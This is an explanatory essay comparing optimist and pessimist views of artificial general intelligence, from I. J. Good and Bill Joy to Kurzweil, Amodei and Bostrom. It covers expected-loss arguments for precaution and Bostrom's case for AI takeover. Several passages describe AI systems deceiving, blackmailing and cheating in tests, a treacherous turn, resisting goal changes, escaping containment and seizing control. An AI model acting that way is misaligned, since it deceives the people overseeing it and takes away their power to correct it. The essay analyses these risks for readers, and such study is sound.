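# Optimists and pessimists about artificial general intelligence, and the case for taking existential risk seriously at low probabilities

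## General AI, existential risk and the two camps

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else, whereas a general system could learn law, write software or plan an experiment about as well as professionals do. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

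Writers have argued since the 1960s about how general AI would affect the world. Optimists, of whom the American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best known, expect it to be transformative and, on balance, very good, because it would let humanity overcome disease, poverty and ageing. Pessimists, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, expect it to be just as transformative but see a serious chance that it would end human control or human life. Sceptics doubt that general AI is near, or that it would be as powerful as the other two groups expect.

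Pessimists worry that general AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a tenth of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, but a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed no one.

Whether general AI poses an existential risk depends largely on alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. The physicist Max Tegmark, interviewed in Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, says machines must understand people's goals, adopt them, and retain them as they get smarter. He illustrates a failure of understanding with a self-driving car that takes literally a passenger's request to reach the airport as fast as possible, so that he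 arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. A system could also understand what its makers want and still pursue something else. Tegmark illustrates the difficulty of retaining goals with his children, who cared much less about Legos as they grew up. He also asks whose goals the machines should have, which the definition of alignment above leaves open.

### From Good to the Statement on AI Risk

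The hope and the fear both originate in the work of I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. None was built in the twentieth century, although Good had thought it more probable than not, according to excerpts from the paper at organism.earth.

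Later writers usually quote Good's remark that this machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. As the film-maker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, they tend to drop his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat also found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 for an award but never read aloud. In it, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

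The first widely read quarrel on the subject came two years later, in April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read part of his forthcoming book. He felt sure that Kurzweil understated the dangers. His essay grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms). Joy argued that the products of all three can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He added that nuclear weapons had, at least for a time, required rare materials and secret information, while a small group with the right knowledge could misuse the newer technologies.

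Joy considered two ways out, settling space and building defensive shields, and rejected both. He thought shields strong enough to work would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He proposed what he called relinquishment instead, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons, which the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons built on. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because companies rather than government laboratories were developing the new technologies, so inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale. He also granted that each of the new technologies offered "untold promise".

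Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril*. He shared Joy's concerns, had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and often defended Joy against people who called the scenarios impossible, but he objected to the remedy. He argued that the same research yields both cancer drugs and engineered pathogens, so giving up a whole field would deny sick people treatments. A ban would also drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. Kurzweil described the disagreement as one over the "granularity" of relinquishment. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against building physical devices that can replicate in a natural environment, or a design that requires self-replicating devices to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted regulators and technical defences.

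The weak point of Kurzweil's reply is its test case, computer viruses. He took comfort from them because defences developed in response have kept their damage to far less than a thousandth of the benefit people get from computers. But those defences improved because their builders could study successful attacks. Tegmark tells the same story about fire, which people mishandled many times before they invented the extinguisher. He draws the opposite lesson, that nobody should plan to learn from mistakes with nuclear weapons and superhuman AI. Kurzweil's specific rules also all concern nanotechnology. He repeats Joy's question of whether anyone can count on machines more intelligent than people to stay friendly, but offers no rule for that case.

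By 2023 the heads of companies building the systems had come to share the worry. That May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show experts how many others held them. Kevin Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, nor did Yann LeCun, then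 the company's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic, as the German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

Kurzweil did sign, according to *social proof of existential risks from agi*, a list on the web forum LessWrong. The sentence he signed doesn't give a probability, explain how extinction would happen or propose a policy, so a person could sign it while building the technology and expecting things to go well. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many informed people take the risk seriously, but not of how large they think it is.

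### Where the positions fall

These people are better placed on two axes, how powerful they think the machine would be and what they think it would do to humanity, than on a single line from hope to fear. Good held the same view of the machine's power in 1965 and 1998, but he changed his mind about what it would do to humanity.

| Position | How powerful will AI become? | How well will it go? | Examples |
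|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Powerful enough to transform the world | Very well, on balance | Kurzweil; Good in 1965 |
| Pessimist | Powerful enough to transform the world | A serious chance of existential catastrophe | Joy; Good in 1998; Bostrom in 2014 |
| Sceptic | Much less powerful than the others suppose, or not soon | No common view | LeCun |

Optimists and pessimists are close together on the first axis, because both think that superintelligence is possible and would change nearly everything. Sceptics disagree with both groups on this axis. They can be cheerful or gloomy about AI. Someone who expects it to spread false information and destroy jobs, but nothing worse, is still a sceptic in this sense.

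Each person occupies a range on the second axis. Joy reports two estimates of humanity's chances of getting through all the dangerous new technologies, not only AI. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30% or more. Kurzweil, the most famous optimist in the field, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which allows for a risk of nearly 50%. He added that people had always accused him of optimism. If "making it through" means avoiding extinction, the two estimates are compatible, since a 60% chance of survival satisfies both.

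Bostrom is just as hard to place. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made him the pessimists' chief theorist, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that if anyone builds general AI, everyone dies. Bostrom replies, in a passage quoted in the newsletter *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Tegmark warns about AI for much of his interview, but he also says that halting technology would be a recipe for suicide, since an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe out humanity. He calls himself optimistic on the condition that people do the necessary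 work, which is not a prediction that they will.

### What it would mean for the pessimists to be wrong

Advocates of precaution often say it makes sense even if the pessimists are wrong. "Wrong" can mean three things here, and the strength of the argument depends on which one applies.

Pessimists may overestimate the chance of catastrophe, for example by putting it at 50% when it is really 2%. The argument for precaution still applies at 2%. In its simplest form, it rests on expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 2% chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected loss of 160 million lives. The actual outcome would be that either everyone dies or no one does, but expected loss lets us compare a small chance of an enormous harm with the smaller, more likely harms that governments already spend money to prevent.

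If no catastrophe has happened decades from now, the precautions would not necessarily have been a waste. The same is true of house insurance. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss is $400, but the owner pays $600 for a policy because losing the house would ruin her. The year passes without a fire, as it does for 999 owners in every 1,000. Buying the policy was not a mistake, because she had to decide before she knew whether there would be a fire. A year without one does not show that the risk was lower than she thought.

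A year without a fire does provide some evidence about the risk. If a neighbour had put the chance of fire at 95%, a year without one would be strong evidence against his estimate, because he gave that outcome only a 5% chance. It would be almost no evidence against an estimate of 1 in 1,000, since anyone who gave that estimate also expected no fire. Similarly, humanity's survival would be strong evidence against a pessimist who had been nearly certain of doom, but it would barely weaken the case for guarding against a 2% risk.

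The comparison with insurance fails in two ways. Insurance pays the owner after a fire, but nobody would be left to pay after extinction, so precautions have to lower the chance of extinction, as safe wiring lowers the chance of a fire. Insurance also costs only money. If general AI would cure diseases, slowing it down would cost money and also mean that more people die of those diseases, which is the point of Bostrom's surgery comparison.

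Finally, the pessimists may have the wrong mechanism. The usual story has a superintelligence with badly chosen goals outmanoeuvring the people who built it. Showing that this could not happen would rule out one route to catastrophe but leave the others open. In a scenario Joy reprints, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society can no longer run without them, though nobody hands over power and no machine seizes it. (Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. Kurzweil had quoted it in his own book, and Joy took it seriously despite its source.) How much a refutation lowers the total risk depends on how much of that risk came from the refuted mechanism. If nearly all of it did, the case for precaution weakens accordingly.

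### Unknown odds, and whose lives count

Insurers can price fire policies using records from thousands of similar houses, but no such record exists for superintelligence. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty, meaning that no probability can be assigned with confidence. If informed people's estimates run from 0.1% to 50%, the multiplication above gives an expected loss anywhere between 8 million and 4 billion lives, and the same policy could look wasteful or negligent depending on the estimate used. Some theorists respond by averaging the estimates. Others prefer rules that don't require a single probability, such as choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

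The size of the loss is also open to dispute, because it depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we choose, matter. Extinction would be terrible mainly because it would cut short the lives of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. The impersonal view also includes possible future people whose existence depends on our choices. The loss would then extend to every later generation, and Tegmark thinks life could flourish for billions of years on Earth and across other galaxies.

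The choice between these views affects how long it is worth waiting. A fifty-year delay would mean that most of today's adults die before any cure for ageing arrives, so if only present people count, a considerable risk may be worth running to avoid it. If all possible generations count, the delay is worth accepting for even a slightly better chance of having a future at all. This partly explains why Bostrom's position in 2026 differs from his position in 2014, when he called reducing existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view. His 2026 calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* take the person-affecting view. In a note above the online version, he says that he had also planned an impersonal analysis, but set it aside for length and might never write it.

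## The optimists' case that general AI would solve humanity's largest problems

The harm from delaying general AI depends on how much good it would do, and how soon. Kurzweil has worked on that question for decades, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), its sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and many essays and talks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes similar benefits more cautiously. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen worries less about the dangers than either of them.

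### From cheaper computers to the singularity

Kurzweil argues from the history of computing that information technology improves exponentially, because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. The science writer Adam Becker gives an example in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. Someone who earns a dollar a day has $31 after thirty-one days, while someone who starts with a dollar and doubles it every day has more than a billion.

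The standard example in computing is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors (the switches that do the calculating) on a chip doubled about every two years, increasing roughly two-million-fold. Moore also observed that the cost per transistor was falling exponentially. Together, these trends improved the price-performance of computing (the amount of calculation a dollar buys), and Kurzweil extends them far into the future.

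He expects this growth to produce general AI by 2029. He gave that date in a 2014 essay for TIME, *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, while acknowledging that the typical AI practitioner thought it would take several decades. In April 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that it would come by 2029 at the latest, according to *Kurzweil: "Deaths from ageing will disappear after 2032"*, Cha's (2026) report in the South Korean newspaper *Kukmin Ilbo*. General AI could then set off the intelligence explosion that Good described. In Becker's illustration, the first system takes a year or even a few days to design a better one, a task that would have taken its human builders sixty years.

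Kurzweil thinks people would keep up by merging with the machines. He expects brain–computer interfaces to begin adding to human thought in the 2030s. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay the same while the artificial part grew exponentially, so most human thinking would be artificial by the late 2030s. He expects the merger to have multiplied human intelligence a billionfold by 2045, an event he calls the singularity, after the point where a mathematical function tends to infinity. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) covers both his enthusiasm and an objection from the philosopher Susan Schneider. She argues that after enough changes the person who remains may not be the person who started, so people who enhance themselves could end their own lives without realising it.

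Kurzweil expects practical benefits long before 2045. According to a 2025 review by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, he expects in the sequel that computers will search through possible drugs in hours instead of years, and will simulate larger and larger biological systems until researchers can cure diseases too complex for today's medicine. He thinks that within a decade or two, nanotechnology will let people rebuild their bodies molecule by molecule.

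The proportion of people living in extreme poverty halved between 1998 and 2018, which he attributes to accelerating returns. But trade and government policy also changed over those twenty years, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the fall technology caused. He expects AI to put many people out of work, but also to create enough wealth to support those who cannot retrain.

### Escape velocity

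Kurzweil predicts that people will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medical progress adds a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. According to Cha, he told the 2026 conference that people now get back four months of life expectancy for each year they live, and that by 2032 they would get back the full year. After that, he said, deaths from ageing would disappear.

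Suppose a woman has 20 years of life expectancy left in 2026. On Kurzweil's accounting, she would have 14 left in 2032 if medicine didn't improve. But suppose medical progress adds four months to her life expectancy in 2026, and this yearly gain rises steadily to twelve months in 2032. The gain averages eight months over the six years, so she gets back four years and has 18 left. If the gain keeps rising at the same pace, it reaches sixteen months in 2035, and she ends that year with four more months left than she had at the start.

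Reaching escape velocity would start a decline in deaths from ageing, not end them at once. A woman with 18 years of life expectancy can still die next year. On the same straight-line projection, she would have to survive until about 2052 to have 40 years ahead of her, roughly what a woman in her early forties in a rich country has today. Kurzweil expects the gains to accelerate, so he would put that date earlier, but the decline would still take many years.

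His figure of four months a year is also less remarkable than it sounds. According to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), life expectancy at birth rose from about 40 to about 75 over the twentieth century, or just over four months a year. Kurzweil's current rate therefore matches the average for a century with almost no AI, and his forecast needs that rate to triple in six years. Adults may need an even larger increase, because much of the past gain came from preventing deaths in childhood.

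Kurzweil has also changed the date. At the South by Southwest festival in 2024, he said that "diligent" people would get back a full year by 2029. Two years later he said 2032. Part of the difference may be that the earlier date applied only to people who take unusual care of their health. But in 2009 he had claimed that by 2024 technology could restore him to a biological age of forty, and Becker notes that this doesn't seem to have happened.

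In 2010 Kurzweil put the accuracy of his own forecasts at 86%, but Becker reports that some independent estimates are much lower. Kurzweil's figure is weak evidence, because a forecaster who marks his own work can interpret every vague phrase in his own favour. His successes include a 1990 prediction that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997, and a 1999 prediction that drones would be commonplace in war by 2009. Both concern machines, whereas his clear failure concerns the human body. A handful of cases can't prove a pattern, but they are a reason to take his date for general AI more seriously than his date for the end of ageing. The AI date has also become less eccentric. Amodei, who runs one of the leading laboratories, wrote in January 2026 that AI of about this level could be one or two years away.

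### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei is similarly hopeful, but for different reasons. He asks what would happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

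Amodei argues that extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, so he expects such a system neither to solve everything within days nor to add very little. He borrows the economic concept of marginal return, which is what one more unit of something adds when everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Some experiments take weeks whoever designs them, because cells need time to grow. Data may be missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and physics also impose limits. He thinks intelligence could eventually overcome some of these obstacles, for instance through new laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

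He expects the returns to be high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR or mRNA vaccines. He thinks more talent could multiply the rate of these discoveries by ten or more, partly because the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill matters more than luck or slow experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel.

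Progress at ten times the usual rate would fit 50 to 100 years of advances into five to ten years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could fit into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Amodei's list of what this would bring includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness and extending the human lifespan to 150 years. He says he used no rigorous method to produce the list, but readers can check some of it. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. Amodei thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible, which would take nearly 150 years at the current pace. AI would therefore have to do more than compress a century of ordinary progress to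 reach his figure, although even a 64% reduction would be one of the largest achievements in the history of medicine.

Amodei's prediction of a 150-year lifespan has weaker support. He calls it "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the last century and another doubling would continue the pattern. But he accepts that the methods would have to be different, since past medicine mostly prevented early deaths and this would require slowing ageing. As evidence that it is possible, he notes that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and some turtles live for 200 years. He thinks a lifespan of 150 might give most people now alive enough time to reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends life faster than people age, but says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

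### Whether medicine can keep pace with computing

The last few decades offer a rough test of Kurzweil's step from computing to medicine, and cheap computing alone has clearly not produced exponential progress in medicine. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about 33,000-fold in thirty years. A cancer death rate that falls by 2% a year drops by 45% over the same period. Amodei himself reports that the mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who moved into biology over the past thirty years did well but didn't have the transformative effect people had hoped for.

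Amodei replies that those computers only analysed data, while people still had to decide what to try and then try it. He expects AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or human staff, and invents new methods. If he is right, we can infer little about the next ten years from the past thirty.

Becker doubts that exponential growth in computing will continue in any case. Economists at Stanford and MIT found that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that returns are diminishing, the opposite of what Kurzweil's law requires. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer at Berkeley who sits on Intel's board, told him that the cost per transistor had risen in the most recent generations of chips. Transistors also cannot shrink much further, because the smallest are already about the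 size of a silicon atom.

Kurzweil also claims that the whole history of life and technology shows accelerating returns. Becker replies that Kurzweil's list of milestones leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the railway and others that don't fit the curve. People remember more of the recent past than the distant past, so the milestones on almost any list will seem to come faster toward the present.

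These objections seriously weaken the idea that progress accelerates by law. They weaken the forecast of general AI by 2029 less, because AI systems can keep improving for some years without smaller transistors if companies buy more chips and train on more tasks. AI could also supply the growing research effort that Becker describes, since a country of geniuses would provide far more than an eighteenfold increase in researchers. Amodei's forecast depends on the extra researchers more than offsetting the growing difficulty of the problems, and nobody knows whether they would.

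Clinical trials are a harder obstacle. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test, using AI to make discovery ten times faster only cuts the total from twelve years to 8.4. Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. Statistics support this, since detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. A drug that cures nearly everyone can therefore be tested in a much smaller trial than one that adds a few months of life. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks drugs that work really well could go from start to finish in about a year.

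That reply is convincing for infections and for many cancers, where doctors can see within months whether a treatment works, but it is much less convincing for ageing. An adult's mortality hazard, the chance per year of dying, doubles roughly every eight years. If a drug made people age at half the normal speed, their mortality hazard would be only about 4% lower after one year than if they hadn't taken it, and 29% lower after eight years. So even with a drug this effective, researchers would have to either wait for years or recruit an enormous number of volunteers to show that it works.

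Amodei sees this problem and hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurements such as a blood test that would show at once whether a person's ageing had slowed. Researchers would still need time to confirm that people whose biomarkers improve live longer. Computer simulations of patients, which Kurzweil favours, raise the same difficulty. A decade of rapid progress against infectious disease and cancer therefore looks possible if AI becomes as capable as Amodei supposes, but there is very little evidence for escape velocity by 2032.

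### Why Andreessen sees no danger

AI will deliver these benefits only if it does what people want. Andreessen has little doubt that it will. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his investment firm a16z published in June 2023, describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" (quoted in AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). He argues that billions of years of evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, and that AI has no such history. He concludes that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone, because it isn't alive.

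Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another investor, accuses him of packing a remarkable number of questionable assumptions into that one short sentence. One of them is that only living things can pursue goals. A chess program isn't alive and has no desires, but it will reliably find the moves that defeat its opponent. Someone facing a more general system would care about what it was going to do, whether or not it "wanted" anything. (Whether such a system would acquire harmful goals is a separate question, on which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel also disagrees with the pessimists.)

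In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Amodei considers an argument very close to Andreessen's, that we needn't worry about AI turning murderous because nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner doing so. He answers that developers have already seen their systems deceive, blackmail and cheat during tests, and that training an AI system is more like growing something than building it.

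In October 2023 Andreessen added a moral argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that people will die if AI is slowed, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). Another Fortune article (2023) raised the equally theoretical possibility that AI could end lives. Andreessen is right that delay would lead to more deaths if AI would save lives. Bostrom estimates that loss in his 2026 paper, but he weighs it against the chance of catastrophe. Andreessen can leave out that chance only because he believes it is close to zero, so his moral argument depends on his claim that machines cannot have goals.

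### Why Kurzweil expects people to stay in control

In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a *TIME* essay adapted from his second singularity book, Kurzweil (2024) recommends cautious optimism but accepts that people will be unable to fully understand most decisions of a superintelligent system, even if it explains them. He compares it to a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Even the best player in the world might not fully grasp its explanation of a move. He also accepts that superintelligence could be decisive in war, which gives military powers a strong reason to race for it, and that a race makes them more likely to neglect alignment.

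Part of his confidence comes from how many people have access to AI. In the 2014 TIME essay, he contrasted films in which one or two groups fight over "the AI" with the real world, where it is in "1 billion or 2 billion hands". Wide access makes it harder for one person or government to monopolise AI, but it protects much less against a fault in the AI itself, because a billion people may be using copies of the same few systems. Amodei points out that companies train their systems in similar ways and may build them all from a very small number of base models, so they could all fail together.

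Wide access also makes deliberate misuse easier. Amodei observes that people who know how to make a biological weapon are usually stable professionals with a lot to lose, while those who would like to use one usually lack the skill. He fears that widely available, genius-level AI would give them that skill.

Kurzweil also argues that each step towards superintelligence has to win acceptance in the market. He says people will build AI to solve their own problems, so they have strong incentives to make it beneficial, and that the result will reflect human values because "it will *be* us". Buyers punish products that harm them, but they are less likely to notice or care about harm to other people, and a military buyer may want a product that causes such harm. Buyers also cannot reject a product over a fault that appears only after everyone has come to depend on the product.

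In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) responded to the claim that AI will be "us" by asking "which of us?" He expected it to be the wealthy and powerful at first. He added that people also build and control nuclear weapons, but nobody concludes that governments should have left those to the free market.

Kurzweil's own timetable also leaves a gap between general AI, which he expects by 2029, and largely artificial human thought, which he doesn't expect until the late 2030s. For most of a decade, machines at or above the human level would exist alongside people who had barely begun to merge with them. The merger could not make AI safe during those years, which may matter most.

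Kurzweil also cites as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists agreed on safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. He wrote in 2014 that the guidelines had "worked very well", with no significant problems in 39 years. The reviewer for the Cato Institute mentions the hypothesis that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. If it did, the record of biological research would look much worse. A 2017 conference on AI, also named after Asilomar, produced principles that Kurzweil says have influenced laboratories and governments.

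The biologists' guidelines show that researchers can agree on rules before a disaster. But they are a poor precedent for whether such rules would keep working for AI, because a superintelligent system might study its containment and plan a way out, which a modified bacterium cannot do. Military rivalry also makes agreement harder. One of the 2017 principles calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but Kurzweil himself reports that every major military power except China has declined to endorse the campaign against such weapons, and that China supports a ban on their use but not on their development.

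Kurzweil's other precedent is nuclear war. When he was growing up, most people around him thought it almost inevitable, and he takes the fact that it never happened as proof that humanity can handle dangerous technology responsibly. But, as with the house that doesn't burn down, a good outcome does not show that the risk was negligible. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of avoiding one for the 75 years to 2024 would have been 47%. At 5% a year, it would have been 2%, so the absence of nuclear war is evidence mainly against the most pessimistic forecasts of his childhood. Avoiding nuclear war also required governments to restrain themselves and one another, which is a different task from restraining a machine that makes its own plans.

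Finally, Kurzweil expects AI to strengthen defences along with threats. He imagines a system that reads a new virus's genetic material in about a day and then rapidly designs a countermeasure. That would be valuable against a terrorist or a natural pandemic. But in a 2005 passage quoted by Hibbard, Kurzweil wrote that no purely technical strategy will work against a hostile superintelligence, since "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" that a lesser one devises. Hibbard thought this too gloomy, because engineers could try to design the greater intelligence so that it doesn't want to get round the measures. Doing that would mean solving alignment, which is also necessary for any defence that relies on a superintelligent defender.

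Reviewers have complained for twenty years that Kurzweil says too little about this problem. Hibbard found it puzzling that the 2005 book's section on dangers described scenarios for genetic engineering and nanotechnology but none for AI. The 2024 book does better. According to the Cato Institute's review, it distinguishes misuse from two kinds of misalignment, which arise when programmers' instructions fail to capture what they want or when the system learns harmful ways of reaching its goal. Kurzweil turns for guidance to the Asilomar principles, which state what AI ought to do but not how to make it do so. The reviewer shares his general dislike of precautionary regulation but worries that his view is naive, and notes that he doesn't discuss whether advanced AI could itself start a nuclear war. In his *TIME* essay, Kurzweil does mention one technical project, "eliciting latent knowledge",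 which tries to make an AI system report all the relevant information it has instead of what it predicts people want to hear. He calls the project promising but doesn't claim that it works yet.

### Amodei's conditional optimism

Amodei spends much more time on what could go wrong. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the world "if everything goes right", so it is not evidence of how likely that world is. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes how AI systems might act against human wishes, help terrorists kill on a huge scale, or let a dictator or a company seize power. Even peaceful systems might cause mass unemployment or change society faster than it can adapt. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that his optimism depends on AI leaders and governments being candid with the public and taking the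 threats more seriously than they do now. He is both an optimist and a pessimist, because he expects general AI to be very good on balance but also sees a serious risk of catastrophe.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wants developers to train AI systems on principles and the reasons behind them instead of bare lists of rules, to study the systems' inner workings for signs of deception, and to publish the problems they find. He would start with laws that require such disclosure and add stricter ones if stronger evidence of danger appears. Amodei sells AI, so he has an obvious interest in rules that let him keep building it, but he also supports legislation that binds his own company.

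Amodei disagrees with the most extreme pessimists that disaster is the default. They argue that an AI system trained on many tasks will learn that power helps with all of them, and will therefore seek power over people. Amodei calls this a vague conceptual argument that its supporters mistake for proof. They assume that the system will pursue a single goal with complete consistency, but Anthropic's researchers have found that AI models absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. He doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because the text includes many stories about machines that rebel. His own worry doesn't depend on any particular theory of why AI would seek power. Developers cannot yet reliably control or predict what their systems do, and as the systems become more capable, some of their strange behaviour could become dangerous to everyone.

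## The pessimists' case that superintelligence could end human control

Amodei finds the argument that AI would seek power too vague, but Bostrom made it fairly precise, first in a 2012 paper and then in *Superintelligence*. He explains how a machine with no ill will toward people could still take control of the world from them.

### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas today. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people do, because people are cleverer. If machines became cleverer than people, humanity's survival could depend on the machines in the same way.

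Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, finds this kind of comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the machines they build. Bostrom therefore needs more than the comparison. Set out as premises, his argument is roughly this:

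1. AI systems can become far more capable than people at nearly everything, including science, strategy and persuasion.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (orthogonality).
3. It is easier to build a superintelligence whose goal ignores human welfare than one whose goal protects it.
4. Whatever its final goal, a system will usually achieve more of it by staying in operation and gaining resources (instrumental convergence).
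5. The first superintelligence may gain a lead so large that nobody can stop it (decisive strategic advantage).
6. A system with a harmful goal may behave well until it no longer needs to (the treacherous turn).

If all six are true, the first superintelligence could permanently take control from humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs Bostrom's conclusion as being that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", meaning roughly that it could well happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. Bostrom does not claim that it is bound to happen.

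Optimists such as Kurzweil accept the first premise, so their quarrel with Bostrom concerns the others.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claims that intelligence and final goals are orthogonal, meaning that a machine could in principle combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. If it became more intelligent, it would get better at losing but would not start trying to win.

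Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the hope that a superintelligence would discover what is morally right and act on it. He responds with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. In the same way, a machine might lack the faculty needed to respond to moral truths and still plan better than anyone alive.

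Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with different final goals are likely to want some of the same means. Money is useful both for opening a bakery and for staging an opera, so we can guess that someone with either goal would like some, even if we don't know which goal they have. Bostrom lists five things that would be useful to a machine in this way: staying in operation, keeping its final goal, becoming more intelligent, acquiring better technology and acquiring resources.

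Keeping its goal is the least obvious of these and perhaps the most troublesome. Suppose a machine's goal is to calculate digits of pi. If it foresees that its owners will give it a different goal tomorrow, it has a reason to stop them, because with the new goal it would calculate fewer digits. Tegmark worries that a machine might lose good goals as it gets smarter, while Bostrom worries that it would keep bad ones.

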